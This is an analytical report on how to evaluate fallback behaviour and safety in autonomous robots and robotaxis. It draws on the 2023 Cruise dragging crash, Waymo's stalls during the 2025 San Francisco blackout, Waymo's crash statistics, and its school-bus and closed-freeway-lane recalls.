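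The violation counts don't show that 750 milliseconds is safer than 500. There were three violations in 129 takeovers (2.3%) at 500 milliseconds and none in 70 at 750, but if the takeovers are independent, the true rate at 750 could still be about 4%. The smaller distance from the path is better evidence that 750 is safer. All three violations came from the arrangement that could switch between two backups, and Jäger and colleagues trace them to switches straight to the faster one.

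Predicting further ahead can also cause more needless takeovers. On the gentlest curve, each arrangement had 25 to 28 takeovers at 500 milliseconds, although the test plan included at most ten injected faults, so some takeovers must have been repeats or needless. Jäger and colleagues identify one needless takeover, which lasted one control cycle and came after the robot recalculated its path.

The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide whether to switch. The slowest of 81,749 decisions took 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the 50-millisecond control cycle. That is the longest time observed, not a proven upper bound, and it excludes the time the motors take to respond.

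Similar measurements would have made the reactor experiment more useful. Its success rate measures how often the language model produced an acceptable plan in time to avoid the fallback, but a plant operator also needs to know whether the reactor stayed safe after the fallback took over.

### What agent scorecards leave out

Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla (2026), in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity*, argue that existing scorecards for AI agents omit several things that heavy industry needs, including fail-safe behaviour and latency measured against a declared limit. They write that some evaluation tools record how long a run takes, but none compares it with a stated time budget or describes how it varies. This criticism applies more to general benchmarks for software agents than to robotics, where tests such as VLALagBench measure the effect of delay directly.

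One proposal is to compare the median and a high percentile of response times, such as the 95th, with a time budget, while acknowledging that neither is a guaranteed bound. Meeting the budget at the 95th percentile still allows up to one response in 20 to be late. That may be acceptable for a report to a mine dispatcher, but in fault handling a fallback has to cover the late responses.

Guerin and colleagues have not yet built the software to run their proposed benchmark. They timed their prototype, which analyses a mine's performance, on four questions. The answers took 70 to 130 seconds and cost $0.28 to $0.42 each. They say this is not an evaluation, and four answers are far too few to estimate a 95th percentile.

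In *Beyond Component Testing*, a review of 262 papers on validating AI agents, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious about the measures they propose. One of these is the unsafe-action rate, the share of an agent's actions or recommendations that break a safety rule. In an invented example, an agent helps set up an industrial motor using settings that predate a software update. Two of its 25 recommendations are unsafe, a rate of 8%, above the example's 2% threshold.

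Mirto and colleagues warn that this threshold is only an illustration. The 95% interval for two in 25 runs from about 2% to 25%, and it assumes that recommendations are independent, which is rarely true of successive steps in one session. Someone also has to define and label the unsafe actions, and an average can hide a rare but severe one. They recommend using the rate to spot trends and blocking any action that breaks a hard limit, however low the rate is.

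## Fallback failures at Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in the 2025 San Francisco blackout

The wheeled robot that Jäger and colleagues tested strayed from its path when its backup controller took over too late. A fallback that starts on time can still do harm if it is the wrong response or if too many vehicles need it at once. Robotaxis in San Francisco have failed in both ways. In October 2023, a car run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over after a crash. In December 2025, cars run by Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo blocked streets during a power cut while they waited for advice from remote staff.

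### The crash at Fifth and Market

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan and a driverless Cruise car set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had cleared the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan's driver hit her without braking. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the next few seconds from the Cruise car's data. Cruise (2024) published the analysis together with an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

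| Seconds from the Cruise car's contact with the pedestrian | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles an hour; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer away |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her |
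| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

Exponent concludes that the Cruise car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, but its own braking calculation suggests otherwise. The car could have avoided all contact by braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, which was more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her. A human driver would probably have needed those two seconds just to react, but software can respond faster. Exponent does list the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning because the published version is heavily redacted. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) also notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

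### Stopping or pulling over

The events after the impact are much less open to dispute. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose its response to a collision based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car stayed where it was after some collisions, but after many others it pulled over out of traffic, which is often sensible because a car stopped in a live lane may cause another crash.

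The software classified this impact as a collision with the side of the car, although the front had hit the pedestrian. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that supplied the collision detector picked up only her raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact. Because it was already in the outermost lane, it could have stayed where it was even under that rule, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them.

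After misclassifying the collision, the car did what its designers intended. The woman's body was resisting its motion, so the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated this difference as a malfunction, not recognising that a person was underneath, and triggered another fallback, an immediate stop.

The car detected a collision, began the prescribed manoeuvre and stopped with a person pinned beneath it. A log that counts a fallback as complete when the car is stationary would record this as a success. Exponent writes that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

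### Whether the fallback suits the situation

Two measures would have shown the failure. One is fallback suitability, the share of fallbacks in which the chosen response was acceptable in the actual situation. Reviewers have to judge this afterwards from all the evidence, including camera images that the software did not use. If they rely on the car's own classification of the event as a side collision, they will pass the response because it was the right one for a side collision.

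An overall suitability rate can hide the worst cases. If five of 1,000 collisions trap a person and pulling over is right in the other 995, a car that always pulls over has a suitability rate of 99.5% but drags five people. Evaluators need separate rates for collisions with someone under or against the car and for collisions that leave the car exposed to fast traffic.

The car must also choose while it is unsure whether anybody is trapped. Let p be the chance that someone is, D the harm from dragging them and S the expected harm from staying in the lane. Pulling over is the better choice only if:

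p × D < S

If one in 500 such stops leads to a rear-end crash as harmful as dragging a person, the car should move only when the chance that someone is trapped is below 0.2%. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, such as this one, that risk is probably smaller, so the car needs to be even surer that no one is trapped. The same calculation matters for other fleets. Waymo writes in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that its cars are designed to pull over when they detect a collision, whether or not remote staff have confirmed it.

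Few real crashes are available for measuring suitability. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of an investigation, lists only five collisions with pedestrians in the data from Cruise. Evaluators would have to stage most of the cases they need, with dummies or in simulation.

Cruise estimated that its flaw could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance would be about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower. A single crash isn't enough to establish the rate, but it fits the higher one better. Even the lower rate would matter for a large fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the company's mileage at over four million miles a week. At four million, the same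 flaw would cause such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks on average.

### Harm after the fallback begins

The other measure is the harm done between the start of the fallback and the point when the vehicle is secure and someone has taken charge of it. A single injury total in a crash report doesn't separate the initial impact from the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said only that the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it. When nobody can separate the injuries, evaluators can still report what the car did. The Cruise car moved about 20 feet with a person underneath, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, and took seven seconds to stop again.

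Evaluating a fallback maneuver requires a recording long enough to include all of it. On the night of the crash, Cruise's staff worked from a 14-second video that ended before the pullover. They drafted a statement for reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. They received the 45-second version, which shows the dragging, the next morning.

Evaluating fallback behavior also requires someone outside the company to check. Two of Cruise's crash reports to the federal regulator, NHTSA, left out the dragging, although the company's leaders knew about it by then. NHTSA discovered it in video it had requested, and Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

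Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless vehicles. The company said a car with the new version would have remained stationary in the October 2023 crash. This tests the software against only one collision, and a car that never pulled over after any collision would also pass. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had gone out of business.

### More than 7,000 dark signals

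In 2023, one Cruise car took the wrong fallback action. During the 2025 San Francisco blackout, Waymo cars together blocked streets, although each car's action would have been reasonable on its own.

Waymo's cars use remote assistance, in which a distant human advises the car but does not drive it. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

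Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests from the cars rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and some cars stood at intersections until somebody answered. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

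A 96% recovery rate does not distinguish a two-minute stop from a 40-minute one. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written partly on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes some of the longer stops. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to an active fire, and a public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes. The agency identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency, but it also finds it hard to separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout.

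The 829 cars averaged almost two long stops each. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is roughly the number of stops, not cars. It also counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, which fits Waymo's percentage. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved, while the city's records show at least four.

Another early suggestion was that the cars had lost contact with their remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds somewhere to pull over. If the cars behaved as designed, long waits at intersections fit a backlog better than a lost connection, though some cars may have had both problems.

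### How a queue stops a fleet

Waymo keeps its rate of requests confidential, so the mechanism is easiest to see with invented numbers. Take 800 cars and 20 assistants, each of whom needs 30 seconds to answer a request. The average number of busy assistants is:

cars × requests per car per hour × 30/3,600

On a normal day, each car makes one request every two hours, and the whole fleet keeps about three assistants busy. In a blackout, a car might meet a doubtful signal every five minutes and make 12 requests an hour. The fleet would then send 9,600 requests an hour, which would take 80 assistants to answer. The 20 assistants can answer 2,400, so the backlog would grow by 7,200 an hour, or 120 a minute.

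The queue can't grow at that rate for long, because a waiting car doesn't drive to the next signal and make another request. It levels off when the cars still driving make only as many requests as the assistants can answer. At 12 requests per hour of driving, that happens when 200 cars are driving and making 2,400 requests an hour, while the other 600 wait. More than 500 would be waiting within ten minutes of the surge.

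| Requests per car per hour of driving | Assistants needed | Cars standing still | Wait for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | Almost none |
| 2 | 13 | 13 | Less than a second |
| 4 | 27 | 200 | 4.5 minutes |
| 6 | 40 | 400 | 9.5 minutes |
| 12 | 80 | 600 | 14.5 minutes |

The system works almost perfectly up to three requests per car per hour and then fails abruptly. Raising the rate from 0.5 to 2 has no effect on waiting times, but doubling it to 4 would bring a quarter of the fleet to a halt, so a company might overestimate how many more requests it could handle.

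The hypothetical example's ratio of one assistant for every 40 cars is close to Waymo's real one. In February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo's assistants serve several cities, so a city in trouble can draw on staff that the others don't need, but not every assistant is trained for every kind of request.

Normal workloads are also a poor guide to such an event because they include many requests that don't need a person's reply. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before a person replies. But a car waiting for confirmation at a dark signal stays in the queue until an assistant deals with it.

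### Why tests of single cars miss a shared cause

Testing one Waymo car at 7,000 dark signals on 7,000 ordinary days would probably not have revealed the problem. The car would have requested confirmation each time and received it within seconds, because the rest of the fleet would not have been requesting it too.

The usual statistics have the same gap. If each of 800 cars has an independent 0.5% chance of a long stop in any given hour, there are four stops an hour on average, and 20 in one hour would practically never happen. If instead a shared cause stops all 800 cars in one hour out of every 200, and nothing goes wrong otherwise, the chance for each car is still 0.5% and the average is still four. No amount of data on a single car could be used to distinguish the two cases, although people in the city would notice the difference at once.

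A shared cause can also disable the measures meant to limit the damage. Waymo's own facilities lost power, so at about 3 pm the company began calling cars back to its depots. At a city hearing in March 2026, it said that the surge in requests had also slowed answers on its hotline for emergency services. Meanwhile, the city's 911 dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day and the fire department 58% more, so the people who might have moved the cars were needed for other work.

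### What a fleet test should report

A better test would put a simulated fleet through one shared event, such as a blackout, using the company's real staffing levels and software for assigning requests. It would report at least four results.

**Peak load** is the highest rate of requests divided by the rate at which staff can answer them. In the example it is four. A queue grows whenever requests keep arriving faster than staff can answer them, so testers should raise the load until the system fails and report the load at which it failed.

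**The tail of the response times** has to be measured over the worst hour, not the whole year. At one request every two hours, the 800 cars would make about 3.5 million requests a year if they ran around the clock. An hour of overload would add about 2,400 slow answers, with an average wait of about 13 minutes. That would raise the yearly average by only half a second, and because the slow answers would be less than 0.1% of the total, even the 99.9th percentile would look normal. Waymo's statement that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average could therefore be true without reflecting response times during a blackout.

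City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. The calls averaged five minutes, but one lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Automotive Fleet reports that California's 2026 rules require a response within 30 seconds on the link between emergency crews and the company.

**The number of cars stopped in lanes** should be reported as the peak at any one time, along with the cars' locations. A total for the day, such as Waymo's 1,593, doesn't show how many cars were in the way at once. Locations matter because a car blocking a fire station exit may do much more harm than one waiting in a parking space.

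**Time to clear** runs from the start of the event until the last car has left the traffic lanes, including cars that people have to retrieve. The time at which a company suspends service is not a good substitute, because incident reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. According to a California Legislature analysis, a state bill, SB 1246, would require the company to move each obstructing car within five minutes if it could still drive, or within 30 if it needed staff or a tow truck. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, reported in August that the bill was awaiting a vote in the State Assembly.

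Outsiders can't work out most of these figures for the December blackout. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars there were per remote assistant. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that none would disclose how often its remote staff step in. Several disclosed the delay in sending data between car and assistant, which for Waymo is typically 150 to 250 milliseconds each way. That delay matters if a person is steering remotely, but it is trivial compared with a queue of several minutes.

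### Waymo's changes and its critics

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure", not a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. When the trouble began is disputed. Waymo reports no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours, but at 2:20 pm firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it, and the city's calls to the hotline began around 3 pm. Even by Waymo's account, almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension, while in the example most of the fleet is at a standstill within ten minutes.

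Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, puts more of the blame on the design. In Smith's view, a car has not reached an acceptable minimal risk condition if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of the term needs a minimum standard. Under the usual scale of automation, a level 4 vehicle handles its own fallback, while a level 3 vehicle relies on a person. Smith suggests that a car that simply stops in traffic until someone replies arguably belongs at level 3.

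Both criticisms have merit, because the jam resulted from both a shortage of assistants and cars that waited in the road. If the cars had been able to pull over while they waited, the same shortage would have lost Waymo some fares but disrupted traffic in the city much less. A car can't always pull over at the front of a busy intersection, but it could turn off before reaching one if the wait is likely to be long.

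Smith also speculates that the industry's systems for sorting requests may be poor. Pictures from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who responds to a blocked car achieves nothing until someone responds to the car in front, so a system that treats every car separately can waste scarce staff time. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a way to prioritise operational problems.

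Waymo's other changes mainly reduce the number of requests. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, and the cars use that context to cross dark signals with fewer confirmations. An automatic alert warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example, cutting requests from 12 to two per hour of driving would nearly eliminate the wait, while achieving the same result by adding staff alone would take about 80 assistants instead of 20. Reducing requests is probably more effective, but it removes a check that Waymo introduced out of caution. Evaluators should therefore also measure its effect on safety, for instance by counting how often cars cross a dark signal out of turn before and after the change.

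Marking a blackout also doesn't help with other emergencies. Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), wants regulators to demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, which might block roads and cut communications as well as power. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both favour extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size.

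San Francisco has similarly asked the state for emergency plans that match the size of the fleet, are rehearsed with the city and are updated as the fleet grows. Waymo says the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address in its current rulemaking. The example supports the city's request that plans match fleet size. With 1,600 cars and 40 assistants, the system would still fail at three requests per car per hour, so hiring in proportion to the fleet would not make a failure any less likely, but a blackout would leave 1,200 cars stopped in the streets instead of 600.

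## Waymo's crash record and its traffic violations, 2025–2026

Crash statistics don't include robotaxis that block an intersection without hitting anything or drive past a stopped school bus while children are getting off. Waymo's crash statistics are very good, yet in November 2026 federal regulators were investigating its cars for passing school buses, and California banned them from its freeways for entering closed lanes. A good crash rate is compatible with these violations because it averages over every mile a car drives, while the violations can occur in only a few of those miles.

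### 271 million miles against human drivers

Waymo publishes the crash comparison itself. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June 2026. It estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, and it counts Waymo's crashes regardless of fault. The published differences and percentages imply these totals:

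| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals here allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human figure as exact, so they don't cover errors in the benchmark.

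Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The totals don't separate cases in which a Waymo hit the car ahead from those in which another driver hit the Waymo.

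### The benchmark and its critics

Waymo chose the method, but the crashes come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and Waymo publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat the count. Quartz (2026) writes that the research was peer-reviewed and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Quartz describes the result as a comparison with people driving identical routes at the same time, which overstates how close the match is. Still, the benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high to explain the whole gap in injury-crash rates. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be less favorable to Waymo, since the human average includes drunk and distracted ones.

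People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the benchmark to match. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction is 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes the human drivers look better than they were.

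Waymo's count of serious injuries could miss some crashes, however. Waymo requests a police report only for crashes that it initially reported to NHTSA as serious or fatal, and counts the crash if the police agree. It would therefore miss a crash that first seemed minor but that the police recorded as serious. It also leaves a case as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. The total is only three crashes, so three more would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

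Waymo has still driven too few miles for a firm conclusion about deaths alone. At one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the US average for human drivers, a fleet would average 2.7 fatal crashes in 271 million miles and have a 7% chance of none. Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate was below the human rate would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 470 million with one.

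### Cars that drove on past school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a news report. It noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

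Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed for a recall on 10 December. Its cars are designed to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. This design caused no known problems until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. The new software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing it, so the car drove on to clear the way. A test of whether the cars could detect school buses might have missed this problem.

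Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before it decided to issue a recall. It knew of 12 citations but no collisions linked to the fault. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company said on 5 December that it believed its fixes were sufficient. It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

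Eleven months later, on 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a completed recall solved the problem. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential. Local records give a partial count. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools documented six. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

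### Rare per mile, common per bus

The 12 citations came from about nine weeks in which the faulty software was in wide use. At two million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 18 million miles in that time, so there was one citation per 1.5 million miles. That rate seems low because a car can break this rule only when it meets a stopped school bus, and nearly all of those miles had none.

Waymo's number of encounters is not public, so the table uses two invented values:

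| Miles between encounters with a stopped school bus | Encounters in 18 million miles | Citations per million miles | Citations per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,800 | 0.67 | 1 in 150 |
| 100,000 | 180 | 0.67 | 1 in 15 |

Citations also undercount violations. If only a quarter of violations led to a citation, the true rates would be about 1 in 38 and 1 in 4.

A company can lower its rate of school-bus violations per mile without changing how its cars behave around school buses. Driving another 18 million miles at night, when school buses aren't running, would halve the rate to 0.33 per million miles.

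In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the right denominator for a violation rate. Waymo's count needs an independent check, because a car that fails to detect a bus may log neither an encounter nor a violation. Investigators could compare the count with bus timetables and footage from cameras on the buses. Any comparison with human drivers needs the same denominator. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board reviewed data on how often people pass school buses illegally.

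### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also entered freeway lanes that were closed for construction, and continued to do so after a recall intended to prevent it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
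| 12 June | Waymo reports a recall of 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| Mid-November | California bans Waymo from its freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo pauses freeway driving nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls |

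NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is the source for the events up to June. In Phoenix the cars didn't recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The update improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and made the cars slow down if they might already be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help.

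The later counts come from the November recall documents, which Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The California DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars, justified banning Waymo's cars from state freeways by citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

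One of the two November recalls concerns cars entering closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no resulting collisions or injuries and is still working on a fix. The other recall concerns officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but the officer was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo had finished the update for this recall by 6 November.

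### Why the fleet sizes differ

Press reports on the November recalls disagree about the number of vehicles. Rivers gives 4,488, while The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871. Both figures are real, but they belong to different recalls:

| Action | Vehicles | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Driverless cars with the fifth-generation system and the faulty software |
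| Closed-lane recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a driver |
| School-bus recall query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Vehicles in NHTSA's review of the December recall |
| Closed-lane and hand-signal recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation cars |

The figure of 3,871 comes from the June filing, and the report that used it for November probably copied the older number. The November total is larger because it includes the sixth generation, and the fleet may also have grown between the two counts.

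These recall figures count every car with the same software, not just the cars that made errors. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, although the filing describes only 13 entries into closed lanes.

### When a harmless violation predicts harm

The link between violations and injuries can be written as a product:

expected injuries = violations × chance that someone is in the way × chance that the car then injures them

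Suppose cars pass stopped school buses 1,000 times, a child is in the way one time in 50, and the car injures the child in one of every 20 of those cases. The expected number of injuries is one. The first 100 violations would most likely injure no one, even though the same fault would have caused all of them.

Waymo argues in its recall report that the cars' sensors and their ability to avoid collisions remained fully functional while they passed the buses. This is a reasonable point about a child in plain view, but a bus can hide a child until the last moment. In January 2026, in a case separate from the school-bus investigation, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA that the injuries were minor. Braking at 7 m/s², a car at 5 miles an hour stops within half a metre, while one at 20 miles an hour needs almost six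 metres, not counting the time to react. Evaluators should therefore record the car's speed during each violation.

The absence of collisions so far is weak evidence that these violations rarely lead to one. Twelve violations without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 22% per violation, and the 11 closed-lane entries in October and November are compatible with a rate of up to 24%.

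A violation predicts harm well if the fault that caused it would also occur with a person present. Software that doesn't recognise a construction zone will drive the car into it whether or not anyone is working there. The car may still detect a worker and stop, but it no longer has the added protection of staying out of the zone.

Other violations are little help in predicting injuries. For example, a car might cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room, but only when the opposite lane is empty. Treating this as equal to illegally passing a school bus would be misleading, and penalising it could make the car drive closer to cyclists. Evaluators can distinguish such cases by recording the car's speed and its distance from the nearest person. If the car breaks the rule only when nobody is close, the number of violations is little help in predicting injuries.

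A good overall crash record can't rule out a dangerous fault of this kind. If a fault near school buses caused one serious injury per 100 million miles, Waymo would have had about six serious crashes instead of three, still about 90% fewer than the benchmark. The record is even less informative about closed freeway lanes, because the benchmark excludes freeways. A few dozen violations without injuries also don't outweigh hundreds of avoided injury crashes. A city deciding whether to allow the service should give more weight to the crash record than to the violations, but a regulator deciding whether the cars may drive past road workers needs data on how the cars behave near them.

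### Finding out whether a fix worked

NHTSA found that most school-bus incidents came after the update, but the period after it was much longer, so the finding is compatible with either no improvement or a large one. Suppose Waymo's cars drove 18 million miles with the fault before the update and 120 million in the school weeks after it (40 weeks at three million miles a week). If their behaviour had not changed, about 87% of the incidents would have come after the update. If just over half did, the rate per mile fell by about 85%.

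The rate of incidents can fall even if the repair is incomplete. A single new case in which the software drives a car past a school bus because it calculates that the car is obstructing the bus would show that the original fault remains. If the later incidents have other causes, the fix may have worked as designed but been too narrow. In its query, NHTSA will examine both the causes and the adequacy of the remedy.

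Evaluators need many encounters to detect a change in the violation rate. In the example with one citation per 150 encounters and 200 encounters a week, showing with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all would take about 450 encounters without a violation, or just over two weeks. Showing a tenfold improvement would take about 4,500 such encounters, or more than five months of school. If some violations continue and the true rate has only halved, evaluators would need about 7,000 encounters before the update and 7,000 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

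Waymo expressed confidence in its school-bus fix 18 days after finishing the update, a period that included Thanksgiving. Even if its cars had committed no violations in that time, the record would have been weak evidence of improvement. Waymo had also validated the update before release, and that kind of testing can cover far more encounters. Engineers can replay recorded encounters with the new software or stage them on a closed track. Recorded traffic can't react to the car, but this matters little when the test is only whether the car stays still.

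The 13 entries into closed lanes in the June filing happened on only three days, and seven cars made the same kind of mistake on one of those days. Counting cars overstates the amount of evidence because the entries aren't independent: one confusing layout of cones can mislead every car that passes. Evaluators should report both the share of closures that at least one car entered and the share of passing cars that entered. The 11 entries in the autumn show that the June update didn't eliminate the problem. Judging whether it reduced the rate would require the number of closures the cars passed before and after the update, which the incident counts don't include.

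Taking the cars off the freeways immediately stops new entries, but it also ends the encounters that would show whether a later fix works. Waymo will have to get that evidence from simulation, closed tracks or supervised driving before passengers return to the freeway.

Evaluators should also check every update for new faults, including in behaviour it wasn't meant to change. The school-bus fault came from an update to the prediction software. Evaluators should measure how often Waymo's cars have obstructed buses and ambulances since the fix, because the old priority was meant to prevent this. The June update made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, so evaluators should count how often the cars brake by mistake on an open freeway. This is particularly important because front-to-rear crashes are already Waymo's most common type of injury crash on city streets.

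## What California and the United Nations now require to be reported

Much of what outsiders know about Waymo's traffic violations comes from recall filings, school districts and news reports. Since 28 April 2026, California has required companies that run automated vehicles there to report several kinds of failure on a regular schedule. These reports replace an older measure, the disengagement.

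### Miles per disengagement

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, usually because a test driver takes over. Miles per disengagement, a company's test miles divided by its disengagements, is an unreliable measure of safety because companies can change it without changing their software.

One way to lower a car's takeover rate is to test it on easier roads. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 10,000 miles in a quiet suburb and every 1,000 miles in a city centre. If 90% of its 100,000 test miles are in the suburb, it has 19 takeovers, or one every 5,300 miles. If 90% are in the city, it has 91, or one every 1,100 miles.

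A company can also improve its score by telling its test drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes the test more dangerous. Or it can decide afterwards that a takeover was only a precaution, perhaps because a simulation suggests that the car would have handled the situation.

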